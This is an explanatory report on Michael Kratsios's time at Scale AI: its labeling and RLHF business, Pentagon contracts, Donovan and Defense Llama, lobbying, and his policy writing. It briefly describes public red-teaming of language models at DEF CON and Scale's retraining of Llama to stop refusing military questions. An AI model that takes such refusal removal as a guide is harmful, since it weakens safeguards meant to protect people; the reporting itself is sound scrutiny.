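# Michael Kratsios at Scale AI: government business, public views and the return to office

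## The move from the Pentagon to Scale AI

Since March 2025, Michael Kratsios has directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and coordinates federal research policy. He also worked there during Donald Trump's first term, when he wrote federal AI policy. In between, he spent about four years as managing director of Scale AI, a San Francisco company with a stake in that policy. Scale supplies AI developers with training data and sells AI services to businesses and governments, including the Pentagon.

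### Before Scale

Kratsios graduated from Princeton in 2008 with a politics degree, worked briefly as an analyst at Barclays, and then went to work for the investor Peter Thiel. He held compliance and finance jobs at Thiel's hedge fund, Clarium Capital, and was chief of staff at Thiel Capital from 2014 to 2017, according to the questionnaire he filled in for the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025. In 2017 he moved to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as deputy chief technology officer of the United States. *Kratsios Steps In After Griffin Resigns as Pentagon R&D Head* (Thomas, 2020) reports that the office had no director for the administration's first two years and that Kratsios ran it in practice until one arrived in 2019. The Senate unanimously confirmed him as chief technology officer in August 2019.

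In July 2020, Defense Secretary Mark Esper made Kratsios acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering after the previous under secretary resigned. Esper said in the Department of Defense's *DOD Names Acting Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering* (2020) that he wanted someone used to spotting new technologies and working with industry. Kratsios was 33, had never worked in defense, and did the job part time while remaining chief technology officer. He supervised the Pentagon's laboratories, its advanced research agency DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military.

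Kratsios says he managed a budget of over $60 billion. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, gave the same figure, while Thomas put the portfolio at more than $100 billion. The larger figure covers the Pentagon's whole account for research, development, test and evaluation, and the smaller one presumably leaves part of that out. At his first public appearance in the role, hosted by CSET, Kratsios named three priorities. One was to make better use of the Pentagon's special authority to test and evaluate new technology, and testing remained a theme of his at Scale.

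In February 2019, Trump signed the American AI Initiative as an executive order, the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Braswell (2025), in *Michael Kratsios Nomination to Direct OSTP Sent to US Senate*, counts drafting it among Kratsios's biggest projects from his White House years. The order required agencies to treat AI as a research priority and look for ways to open more federal data to outside researchers. It also gave the White House budget office 180 days to write guidance on regulating AI in the private sector.

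*Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020) took 21 months to complete. It told agencies to avoid anything that would "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth." They were to weigh costs against benefits, compare an AI product with whatever it would replace (such as a human driver, who also makes mistakes), and accept that some foreseeable risks were not worth removing. Before writing new rules, they were to consider softer tools such as guidance for a single sector, pilot programs or waivers. Vought, then the budget director, limited the guidance to "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for specialized tasks, which excluded general-purpose chatbots. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, his testimony to two House science subcommittees, Kratsios (2023) still called the guidance "fair and appropriate" in a discussion of large language models, which are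 trained on huge amounts of text and power those chatbots.

### What Scale AI does

Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale in 2016 and ran it throughout Kratsios's time there. Its original business was data labeling, in which people mark, rank or write the examples an AI model learns from. Much of the early work was for companies developing self-driving cars. Workers drew a box around each pedestrian, cyclist and traffic light in frames from a car's camera. After training on enough of these frames, a model can draw the boxes itself, even on streets that weren't in its training data.

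Labeling for language models is less obvious, because there are no objects to draw boxes around. Nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good, but people can usually say which of two answers is better, and developers have built a training method on those comparisons.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks a model whether a landlord may keep a deposit, and the model produces two answers. Answer A is short and confident and cites a law that does not exist. Answer B explains that the rules vary by state and suggests asking the landlord for an itemized list of deductions. A worker reads both, checks the citation and ranks B above A.

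That ranking goes to a second model, the reward model, whose only task is to predict such choices. It assigns each answer a score, r, and the scores imply a probability that a person will prefer B:

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the reward model initially scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.7. The formula then gives a 38 percent chance that the worker picks B. Because the worker picked B, training raises B's score relative to A's. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 62 percent. A single comparison moves the scores far less than that, which is why developers need so many. Once the reward model predicts human choices reasonably well, the developer uses it to train the language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from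 human feedback.

If the workers tend to prefer a confident answer to a correct one, the reward model learns that preference and passes it on. Developers therefore pay for people who can check a legal citation or a piece of code, and for a company to recruit those people and catch their mistakes. Scale uses independent contractors for this work and calls them contributors. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell called them "taskers" and described their work as a core component of Scale's business.

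Scale could move fairly easily from helping train models to checking finished ones, because people who can rank two answers for training can also grade answers for test and evaluation, which means measuring how well and how safely a system works before and during its use. They can also do red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. By October 2023 Scale had published a testing method that combined automated scoring with human graders. It had also built the platform that more than two thousand people used to attack eight language models at the DEF CON hacker conference that August.

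In the same testimony, Kratsios told Congress that Scale "fine-tunes, red teams, or tests and evaluates" almost every top frontier model, meaning the most capable models of their time. (Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples.) He was describing his own company, and his wording would count a developer that bought only one of the three services, but he did name OpenAI and Meta as customers. A company offering all three services could help shape a model and also evaluate it, which is relevant when its managing director recommends more testing.

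Investors valued Scale at almost $14 billion in May 2024. In June 2025, after Kratsios had left, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the company and hired Wang (Nusca, 2025, *Why Meta hired Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang*). By the following summer, Scale expected its business selling AI applications to companies and governments to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026).

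### The job

Kratsios started in March 2021, about two months after leaving government. The news came out on May 27, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Scale had hired him as head of strategy. Scale's notice, which the trade site AIwire carried on June 1, named him managing director and head of strategy, with a broad brief to speed up the development of AI "across industries" (*Former US CTO Michael Kratsios Joins Scale AI*, 2021). According to Braswell, he told the Journal that his role was to bring AI pilot projects to enterprises, so both descriptions are of commercial work.

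The résumé Kratsios gave the Senate Commerce Committee four years later describes a larger job, with a prominent place for government. He wrote that he led business strategy and global affairs and "oversaw enterprise and public sector business," along with international expansion and dealings with governments and policymakers. The two accounts need not conflict, since his role may have grown and a candidate for public office has reasons to stress public work. But the résumé is the fuller description and he submitted it to the Senate, so it is the better guide to his responsibilities. The unit that sold to the government reported to him, at least for some of the period. He told senators that he had no part in the side of the business that dealt with contributors.

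In the questionnaire, the committee asked Kratsios to describe anything he had done in the past ten years to influence legislation or "the administration and execution of law or public policy," directly or indirectly. He answered "None." Read literally, that cannot be right, since he had made public policy for a living for four of those years and had testified to Congress on AI regulation as a Scale executive in October 2023. He listed the testimony elsewhere in the same document, so he was hardly hiding it. He most likely took the question, which also asks for the names of clients, to be about paid lobbying.

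### What the rules allowed in 2021

For someone in his position, the law mainly restricted lobbying. In 2017 Trump required his appointees to sign an ethics pledge that included a five-year ban on lobbying their former agencies, according to The Hill's *Trump axes Biden-era ethics order, lobbying restrictions*. He withdrew the pledge on his last full day in office. Under the White House's *Revocation of Executive Order 13770* (2021), it stopped binding current and former officials at noon on January 20, two months before Kratsios started at Scale.

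The statutes remained in force. A criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 207(c), bars certain former senior officials for one year from contacting their old office to influence it. Section 1045 of the defense authorization act for 2018 added a stricter rule for the Pentagon. The law-firm briefing *Strict New DOD Revolving Door Prohibitions Effective Now* (2018) explains that this rule applies to more kinds of lobbying and to contact with more officials, including some outside the Pentagon. DeLacy, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, reads the ban as lasting one year for civilians at the two lowest levels of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top federal appointees, and two years for those at Level III or higher.

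An under secretary of defense is at Level II. On that reading, a departing under secretary could not have lobbied the Pentagon until January 2023, a ban that would have covered most of Kratsios's first two years at Scale. It is less clear whether the ban applied to him, because he was only acting in the post and also held a White House job throughout. It is unknown how the Pentagon's lawyers classed him.

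Even under the stricter rule, he could have taken the job and overseen a unit with Pentagon customers. He would have had to leave the lobbying to colleagues and could not have helped them with it behind the scenes. IDA, a research institute that reviewed these laws under an agreement with the Pentagon, thought the ban on behind-the-scenes help was too broad and called section 1045 the most problematic provision it studied.

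Kratsios's move to industry was ordinary. The Government Accountability Office found that the 14 major defense contractors it examined had hired about 1,700 recent former senior and acquisition officials from the Pentagon (*Post-Government Employment Restrictions*, 2021). Kratsios differed mainly in joining a five-year-old AI company.

### Other posts, and when he left

Kratsios had other affiliations throughout his time at Scale. He became a distinguished fellow at the Council on Competitiveness, a Washington policy group, in February 2021, before he joined the company. In 2022 he sat on the board of managers of the US defense arm of Improbable, a British simulation company. He joined the board of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, in May 2023, and became a visiting fellow at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI in April 2024. He also consulted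 for HySpecIQ, a satellite-imaging company, in 2021, advised the University of Oklahoma on research, and became a senior advisor to the investment firm Dunes Point Capital in February 2024.

Kratsios has given conflicting dates for when he left Scale. In the Senate questionnaire, he listed the job as running from 2021 to 2025, but in two answers about conflicts of interest in the same document, he wrote that his employment ended on January 17, 2024. In the financial disclosure he filed as a nominee, reproduced in ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios*, he dated the job from March 2021 to January 2025, but a note on his stock options said that his employment ended on January 17, 2021. He gave the January 2021 end date again in his annual filing from June 2026, *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (Kratsios, 2026).

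The 2021 date cannot be right, because it falls two months before he started. The 2024 date is more plausible. He took the Dunes Point position the following month and the Stanford one in April, which may suggest that he had more time available.

But the rest of the evidence is against a departure in early 2024. Fortune (2024) described him that November as Scale's current managing director and cited a Politico report that he was already working on technology policy for Trump's transition. In the questionnaire itself, he wrote that he had worked at Scale "for the past four years," but he would have worked there for less than three if he had left in early 2024. The 2026 disclosure is even stronger evidence against that date. It covers calendar year 2025 and asks only for positions held during that period, and Kratsios listed Scale on it, along with $21,953 in salary or bonus from the company.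 A late bonus could explain the payment, but it wouldn't explain why he listed the position.

The two odd dates, January 17, 2024 and January 17, 2021, differ only in the year. Almost certainly, Kratsios left on Friday, January 17, 2025, the last working day before Trump's second inauguration, and he or whoever prepared the forms mistyped the year twice and then copied the mistakes.

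## Scale AI's business with the US government, 2021–2024

In public records, most of Scale's federal income during Kratsios's time there came from a single Army contract, which the company won about five months before he joined. The deals it announced while he was there drew more attention but brought in much less recorded income. Public records omit classified contracts and may not list sales through resellers under Scale's name, so the company's total government income was probably higher.

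### The Army contract

On September 29, 2020, the Army Research Laboratory hired Scale to develop labeled datasets for military AI, at a fixed price of $90.9 million over almost four years. Later changes raised the contract's ceiling, the most the Army could spend, to $110.2 million, according to HigherGov's *W911QX20C0051*, a commercial copy of the federal spending record. By the time the work ended in September 2024, the Army had made a binding commitment, called an obligation, to pay $105.6 million. The obligation is unusually close to the ceiling for one of Scale's deals.

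The contract was almost certainly for Project Maven, the Pentagon program that uses AI to analyze drone footage and that Google employees protested in 2018. Jeans and Cai's *Defense Contractor Scale AI Quietly Scrapped Deal With Chinese-Owned TikTok*, a Forbes investigation from early 2024, reported that Scale's first Pentagon contract was for Maven, ran for four years and was worth around $100 million. It brought in most of the company's federal revenue as of 2023. Scale declined to discuss Maven with Forbes but later confirmed four years of work on the program, according to Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI*. The buyer is also consistent with Maven, which had bought its earlier AI work through the same laboratory and Army contracting center, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven*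 (2022). Scale presumably labeled the vehicles, people and buildings in aerial footage, much as it labeled street scenes for carmakers.

Kratsios was acting under secretary of defense when the Army made the award, and his responsibilities included the Pentagon's laboratories. No public evidence connects him to the award, which the Army's contracting command handled using Army research money.

The Pentagon received only one bid, and Forbes's sources said that defense officials had asked Scale to apply. One source said that the government "held their hand through the process." A Pentagon spokesperson responded that the department follows contracting rules. The laboratory had used a broad agency announcement, an open call for companies to propose their own research, which makes a single bid less surprising.

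### The $249 million agreement

In January 2022, Scale AI announced that the Pentagon had selected it as a "government-wide AI partner" under an agreement with a $249 million ceiling. The buyer was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which soon became part of the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The agreement was for test and evaluation rather than data labeling, Scale's original business. Pomerleau (2022) lists 14 kinds of service, from test planning to trials with users, of which only dataset development resembles data labeling.

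Scale did not mention that 78 other companies had the same agreement. JAIC said the limit for each company was $15 million, so Scale could not have collected close to $249 million. The $249 million appears to be a cap on all the companies' orders combined.

The agreement also did not guarantee any orders. A blanket purchase agreement sets terms in advance, and the government commits money only when an agency places an order. As of April 2025, agencies had committed no money to Scale under this agreement, according to HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073*. HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E)* also lists zero commitments for all 79 companies.

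Jeans and Cai called Scale's announcement misleading, which seems fair. Two years later, Demarest (2024), a defense reporter, still wrote that Scale had "won a nearly $250 million contract." John Brennan, general manager of Scale's public sector business, told Forbes that the company was working under several other contract arrangements.

Kratsios probably had little to do with the bid. He started at Scale in March 2021, and the bid was due on March 12, according to HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Test and Evaluation Blanket Purchase Agreement* (2021). The announcement quoted only Wang.

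In the fall of 2022, some Scale executives feared that Wang was putting the government business at risk. He had pushed through a pilot project with TikTok, worth less than $1 million, while the US government was reviewing the app's Chinese ownership on national security grounds. Scale ended the talks within a month, after Forbes reported that TikTok's parent company had planned to track Americans' locations. Wang said that no data or money had changed hands. Jeans and Cai do not mention Kratsios, so his view of the deal is unknown.

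### Donovan

Scale released Donovan, its best-known military product, in May 2023. Scale AI (2023) said that it was using the platform to put the first large language model on a classified network for the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, but did not publish a price.

An ordinary chatbot has never seen a unit's own orders or last night's intelligence reports. Donovan was Scale's way of giving a model access to them. In a hypothetical case, a planner wants to know which bridges on a route can carry a tank:

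1. Before anyone asks a question, the unit connects Donovan to its files. They can include emails, intelligence reports, orders and satellite imagery, according to Scale's early description, which Ohio State University's *Donovan* reproduces. Donovan organizes the files so that a language model can use them.
2. The planner types the question, and Donovan looks for relevant material. It probably does this as most such systems do. They cut documents into short passages, turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, do the same with the question, and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Donovan can also query a database.
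3. The model writes an answer from what Donovan has found, perhaps that two bridges are strong enough and that a flood damaged the third.
4. The answer comes with links to its sources, as an early version of Scale AI's product page explains. The planner can open the engineering report and check the weight limit.

Scale also kept adjusting Donovan based on human feedback, using the same training method as chatbot developers. Donovan's links to reports help a careful planner catch a misread report. They are less useful when the search has missed a report altogether, because that report has no link.

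Army officers disputed Scale's claims about Donovan. The company had announced that the corps would use Donovan for "critical use cases" and that Donovan could shorten the air tasking order cycle, in which planners assign aircraft to missions, from three days to hours. According to Forbes's sources, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan told Scale's executives that they had overstated the partnership. Donovan was not approved for critical uses, and Scale had no access to the corps's air tasking orders. Months later General Michael Kurilla, the head of US Central Command, watched a live demonstration and told Wang that Donovan was not ready for production.

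Brennan stood by the announcement and denied that Kurilla had said this. Wang said more than 80 government organizations were using Donovan, but Scale did not answer when Forbes asked whether that included people on a free trial. Two sources said most of the use in late 2023 came from trials and pilots, which the company was struggling to turn into full contracts.

The sources are anonymous, but the contract figures support their account. Jeans and Cai found $90 million in public federal contracts for Scale from 2020 to September 2023. The Maven contract alone had paid out close to $80 million by early 2024, which leaves little for Donovan. Even with Maven, government work was a small part of Scale's business, which had reached $750 million in annualized revenue by late 2023.

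### Red teaming at DEF CON

In August 2023, SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence used Scale's platform to run a contest to test language models at DEF CON 31 in Las Vegas. Anyone at the conference could try to make the models misbehave. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

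The White House backed the event. Mislove (2023), then an assistant director at OSTP, called it the first public red teaming of its kind and presented it as part of President Biden's effort to manage AI's risks.

According to OODA Loop, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with the models over two and a half days, on 21 topics including cybersecurity and misinformation. Participants submitted 6,384 entries for judging, and the organizers accepted 2,702, according to the *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, or about 42 percent of the entries and 15 percent of the conversations. Neither percentage measures how often the models fail in normal use, because participants were trying to break them and chose which attempts to submit. Still, the contest found thousands of failures in models that their developers had already released or were preparing to release.

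Kratsios cited the contest to Congress two months later as evidence of the value of testing, and he now runs the White House office that supported it. There is no sign that he helped organize the contest.

### Testing language models for the Pentagon

On February 20, 2024, Scale announced that it would help the CDAO test language models for military use. The CDAO wanted a way to tell which models were good enough for which jobs. The contract ran for one year, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing* (2024), and neither side published its value.

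That is harder than testing an image classifier, where a computer can count the errors because a picture either contains a cat or does not. Two accurate summaries of the same report can have no sentences in common, and a small change of wording can make one of them wrong. Scale planned to have military experts decide what a good answer looks like before testing any model.

One task that Scale proposed was organizing the findings of after-action reports, which units write to record what went well or badly in an operation. The method would work roughly as follows:

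1. People from the Defense Department write questions about such reports, together with model answers.
2. Several layers of reviewers check each pair. They keep an answer only if it is as good as one they would expect from a person in the military.
3. Scale holds these pairs back from training. A model that had already seen the answers could score well from memory.
4. Each candidate model answers the questions, and evaluators compare its answers with the approved ones. Slack, Wang and colleagues, in *A Holistic Approach for Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the technical paper behind Scale's approach, divide this kind of work between human experts and AI.
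5. The scores go into a model card, a short document on where a model performs well and where it is likely to fail.

A model that gives acceptable answers to 160 of 200 questions scores 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so a rival that scores 84 percent may be no better. A buyer who wants to tell two good models apart needs many more questions, and military experts have to write and review all of them. This is one reason the CDAO wanted to automate as much of the process as possible.

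The CDAO also wanted models to alert officials when people used them for work the tests had not covered. Scale AI's *Test and Evaluation Vision* describes a similar arrangement, in which a monitoring system sends problematic answers to a human expert and adds them to later tests.

It is unclear how much of this Scale delivered. That November, DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) described its testing work with military partners as "still-unfolding." Scale also had a stake in the results, since OpenAI and Meta were its customers and it was about to offer the military its own model. Having military experts write and approve the answers would have given some protection against bias. Scale's announcement of the contract again quoted Wang and did not mention Kratsios.

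### Defense Llama

Scale presented that model, Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that the company had spent a year adapting for combat planning and intelligence work, on November 4, 2024. Users accessed it through Donovan. Scale would not say which units or classified networks had it and gave no price.

The adaptation largely addressed refusals. Developers train commercial models to turn down many questions about warfare, and the models still did so on secure military networks. Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery and a Marine reservist, told DefenseScoop that an officer will "slam the laptop closed" if he asks for help in an exercise and the model advises him to seek a diplomatic solution. Tadross's team trained Llama on military doctrine, the law of armed conflict and Pentagon policy. They then used human feedback to adjust its tone, with examples based on the intelligence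 agencies' style guides.

In a demonstration, Tadross asked which munition would destroy a hardened structure with the least damage to a civilian building nearby. Another commercial model declined to answer. Defense Llama wrote a long answer about the hardness of the target, the distance to the building and other factors. It also answered a question about Iran's tactics that the other model refused, and Tadross judged the answer to be in line with what Iran had done. The demonstration showed that Defense Llama would answer such questions, but two examples chosen by the seller are very little evidence of how often its answers are right.

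Later that month the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, awarded Scale $1.26 million, with a ceiling of $2.07 million, for a prototype called Project Ascend, according to Govly. Much larger ceilings came after Kratsios left. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on one CDAO agreement from $100 million to $500 million, according to Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026).

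### Objections to military use

Demarest noted in 2024 that the Pentagon's use of generative AI was still disputed. A chatbot that finds files is useful, but the same technology can help with disinformation and cyberattacks.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, is more worried about the pace of adoption. She told DefenseScoop that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the Pentagon had allowed for four later contracts with AI developers. She also pointed out that the Pentagon had cut its operational testing office in half. Her argument applies fairly strongly to a model that gives advice on munitions, though she was not talking about Scale.

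Tadross answered that "the risk of not adopting these technologies is actually greater" than the risk of adopting them in a measured way. He expected language models to let fewer people at headquarters handle more information and decide faster. The Pentagon had set up a task force in August 2023 to study generative AI, and JAIC had earlier called rigorous testing critical to using AI responsibly.

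The Pentagon's practice was less reassuring. JAIC's agreement for buying tests had no recorded spending three years after it began. Military users were already trying Defense Llama on classified networks while Scale's testing work was unfinished. If a headquarters can manage with fewer staff by using a model, it will also have fewer people to notice the model's errors.

### Lobbying

Scale spent $3.23 million on federal lobbying from 2021 to 2024, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government.

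| Year | Spending | Outside firms named | Stated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $340,000 | None | Data infrastructure for AI; more AI programs in the annual defense authorization act |
| 2022 | $1,170,000 | Ballard Partners ($120,000) | Job creation through public-private AI partnerships, among others |
| 2023 | $860,000 | Cornerstone Government Affairs, Halcrow Group | AI provisions in the defense authorization act |
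| 2024 | $860,000 | Cornerstone Government Affairs ($240,000) | Mainly the defense authorization act |

Jeans and Cai, working from Scale's lobbying disclosures, calculated a somewhat lower total of $1.95 million from 2020 through September 2023. The Revolving Door Project's numbers for 2021 to 2023 add up to $2.37 million. The two counts agree only if Scale spent at least $420,000 in the last quarter of 2023, almost half of that year's total. More likely, the two sources counted some payments differently, perhaps the fees of outside firms. Under either count, Scale spent a few million dollars on lobbying and received over $100 million from its main federal contract.

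The defense authorization act was a natural target, since Congress uses it to set up Pentagon programs. Scale also argued its case in public, urging the government in a 2023 policy paper to require testing of any language model on a government network. There are good reasons for such a rule, and it would also have created demand for a service Scale sold.

The Revolving Door Project says the 2021 lobbying took place "under Kratsios's leadership." The phrase is imprecise because Wang ran the company, though Kratsios's job included dealing with policymakers. The group does not identify him as a lobbyist.

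Kratsios oversaw Scale's public sector business, but there is no public evidence that he negotiated or signed any of these contracts. He named the CDAO and the Army as clients in his 2023 testimony but listed no individual contracts in his Senate questionnaire. The executives who spoke for the government business in the press were Wang, Brennan and Tadross.

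## What Kratsios said about AI, China and data

While he worked at Scale, Kratsios published three opinion articles and co-wrote a research study, all of them about China. His main statement on AI from those years is his testimony to Congress in October 2023. As head of OSTP, he still defends the approach to regulation he described in that testimony, but he has changed his mind about whether Congress should pass new legislation.

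He started with talks to specialists. In his questionnaire for the Senate Commerce Committee, he listed four for 2021, all question-and-answer sessions. One in September was about where the United States had an advantage in key defense technologies and how to capture it, and one in November was about adopting AI faster. Both subjects suited his background as a former Pentagon research chief and his new job at a company that sold AI to the Pentagon. He listed no talks for 2022, four for 2023 and seven for 2024, by which time ChatGPT had drawn a much larger audience to AI.

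### Banned equipment in states and cities

In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying equipment from five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera. The ban, known as section 889, did not apply to states and cities. In *Banned in D.C.*, a study for CSET, Corrigan, Fontanez and Kratsios (2022) found from procurement records that at least 1,681 state and local bodies had bought the companies' products or services between 2015 and 2021. Only five states had limited such purchases on security grounds, and some of their laws had loopholes.

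The sums were small. The study counted about 5,700 purchases worth $45.2 million, according to Fox News' *US ranked 'weak' by military index*, or roughly $27,000 per buyer over seven years. All were outside the federal ban, and some predated it. But the count probably misses many purchases, because dozens of other companies sell Dahua's cameras under their own names and the purchasing records were not standardized, as Route Fifty's *Public Entities in Nearly Every State Use Federally-Banned Foreign Tech, Report Says* (2022) pointed out. A camera's price may also understate the harm it can do in a sensitive building.

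Corrigan and colleagues described three dangers. Manufacturers might build in backdoors, deliberate weaknesses that let outsiders in. A foreign government might recruit the technicians who service the equipment. And the United States might come to depend on its main rival for technology it needs. Most supporters of the bans had relied on the backdoor argument, which Corrigan and colleagues treated cautiously. Researchers had found weaknesses in Huawei and Hikvision products, but it was unclear whether Beijing had ordered them or they were ordinary bugs. Chinese hackers could also often get into a network more easily without a backdoor.

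Corrigan and colleagues also explained that local officials kept buying because the equipment was cheap. A basic Hikvision dome camera cost about $90, less than half the price of similar ones from Canadian, Japanese and South Korean firms. They therefore did not expect a school district to work out the security risks alone. They wanted Washington to keep a single list of banned products that states could adopt, and to spend more on replacing equipment already installed. They also wanted the Commerce Department to use its existing power to block risky purchases, including those by private buyers.

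On November 1, 2022, Kratsios and Corrigan made the argument to a wider audience in Foreign Policy, according to CSET's *U.S. State and Local Governments Still Buy Banned Chinese Tech* (2022). Later that month the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new Huawei and ZTE equipment, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Bans New Huawei Equipment Sales over 'Unacceptable Risk' to National Security*. Congress had ordered the commission to act a year earlier, so the study deserves little credit for the change, though it had recommended something very similar.

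Scale's short-lived talks with TikTok took place that same fall.

### The science agreement with China

Kratsios next opposed a treaty-like agreement that Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in 1979. It set terms for joint research and exchanges of scientists between the United States and China, and it was due to expire on August 27, 2023. Five days before that date, *End The STA*, an article by Kratsios in The American Conservative, urged President Biden to let the agreement lapse, calling it a conduit for stolen research. Jamir (2024) names Erik Jacobs as the article's co-author.

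They argued that the countries' shared scientific interests were mostly in fields with military uses. Biotechnology can help make weapons, AI can be used to run a surveillance state, and quantum computers may one day break codes. They wrote that China had kept exploiting American openness even after the two governments added protections for intellectual property in 2018. The United States had nearly 60 science agreements with friendlier countries and could put its effort into those. They were open to future work with Chinese scientists if Beijing changed its policies.

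The evidence did not fully support the argument. The article suggested that joint atmospheric research had helped China build the surveillance balloons that crossed the United States in early 2023, but it showed no connection. It contrasted more than 300,000 Chinese students in America with about 350 Americans in China, down from nearly 15,000 in 2011. Part of that fall happened because China shut out most foreign students during the pandemic, and most Chinese students could have come to America without the agreement. The article also said that senior officials had not met under the agreement since 2016. That is good reason to think the agreement was doing little, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was doing great damage.

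Many scientists wanted to keep it. The Stanford physicists Steve Kivelson and Peter Michelson spent a weekend writing a letter defending it and had more than 1,000 endorsements by the expiry date, according to Scientific American's *Broken U.S.-China Science Cooperation Needs Repair, Not Persecution*. They thought the government should encourage open cooperation. Whether they or Kratsios had the better case depends largely on what American researchers were learning from China in return, which his article did not discuss.

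Biden at first chose neither course and instead extended the agreement for six months in 2023 and again in March 2024, according to Pielke's *What Future for U.S.-China Science and Technology Collaboration?* In December 2024 the two governments signed an amended version limited to basic research, which partly addressed the worry about military uses. The new text also commits each side to do more to let in the other's researchers and equipment and to approve its data requests, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*.

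### Cranes

In a September 2023 Newsweek article, which DredgeWire's *China Poses Security Threat at American Ports* (2023) reproduces, Kratsios warned that Beijing could use the software in port cranes to collect data from port computers or to stop the cranes working. Many of these cranes, which lift containers on and off ships, come from ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned company. Nearly $5 billion of cargo passes through American ports every day. He pointed to the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, in which criminals who only wanted money disrupted fuel supplies across the eastern states.

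The article's new evidence was that ZPMC had made nearly half the cranes at the average American container port. The figure apparently came from *ZPMC and America's Ship-to-Shore Crane Industry*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank whose board Kratsios had joined that May. MITRE's *Chinese technology influence US seaports* puts ZPMC's share of all cranes in US ports at 80 percent. Both could be right, because an average across ports gives a small port as much weight as a large one. If one port has 90 cranes, 80 of them from ZPMC, and another has 10, none from ZPMC, the average port gets 44 percent of its cranes from the company, but the company made 80 percent of the total.

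Kratsios proposed modest steps. The government would pay for better cybersecurity at ports, and its cybersecurity agency would audit the ports. Over time, ports would buy cranes from allied countries and run them on trusted software. The Port of Virginia was already installing American-made software on its new ZPMC cranes.

He went further in the article than in his own earlier study, saying that Chinese law requires manufacturers to install software giving the Communist Party access to their equipment. The study had said only that the party could order companies to do this, and that it was unsettled whether the party had done so. The article gave no example of spying or sabotage through a crane. When Congress considered a bill on crane inspections, the American Association of Port Authorities, whose members had bought the cranes, insisted that the software was safe, according to FreightWaves'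 *Ports call out 'sensationalized' targeting of foreign container cranes*. The Biden administration shared the concern about the cranes. In February 2024 it gave the Coast Guard more authority over cyber threats to ports and singled out the more than 200 Chinese-made cranes, as Fortune's *Biden administration highlights new national security threat* (2024) reports.

Kratsios has kept the same view of China since returning to office. At his confirmation hearing in February 2025 he called it "our most formidable technological and scientific competitor." *Peddling 'China anxiety' won't solve US technological challenges* (2025), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, treated the remark as scaremongering. OSTP has since issued a memorandum on the copying of American AI models, which extends the earlier complaint about stolen research to AI. His writing at Scale was about excluding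 Chinese equipment and protecting American research. The main addition since then is the administration's aim of selling American AI systems abroad before China sells its own.

### The October 2023 testimony

On October 18, 2023, Kratsios testified to two House science subcommittees on managing the risks of AI. The other witnesses were Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the linguist Emily Bender and Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and Congress was considering whether AI needed its own law or agency. OpenAI's chief executive had told senators in May that AI needed a licensing agency.

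Kratsios disagreed with that approach. He wanted sector-specific regulation, in which existing regulators set rules for each use of AI and ask for more testing where mistakes would do more harm. For example, he said the Food and Drug Administration should test an AI system for medical diagnosis much more strictly than anyone tests a program that recommends movies.

Suppose one company builds a diagnostic product and a movie product on the same language model. Before the diagnostic product goes on sale, the FDA would want to know how often it misses a disease and whether it does worse for some patients. The movie product might need no approval at all, since its mistakes are unlikely to do more harm than wasting someone's time. Regulators would judge the two products but would not license the underlying model.

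This approach has real advantages. The FDA already knows how to judge a diagnostic test, while a new AI agency would have to learn. Companies with harmless products would avoid the paperwork. But a general-purpose model can also do harm outside any regulated product. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack is not using a medical device or a bank loan system, so no sector regulator is responsible. By the time a regulator notices the problem, the model may have millions of users.

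Kratsios offered a partial answer by suggesting that the Energy Department could be "a natural home" for the government's work on assessing the risks of frontier models. Its national laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and experts in many fields. They also look after the country's nuclear weapons, so they have useful experience for testing whether a model would help someone build one. He did not say which risks he meant or what should happen if a model failed. Without some power to delay a release, the laboratories could only warn people.

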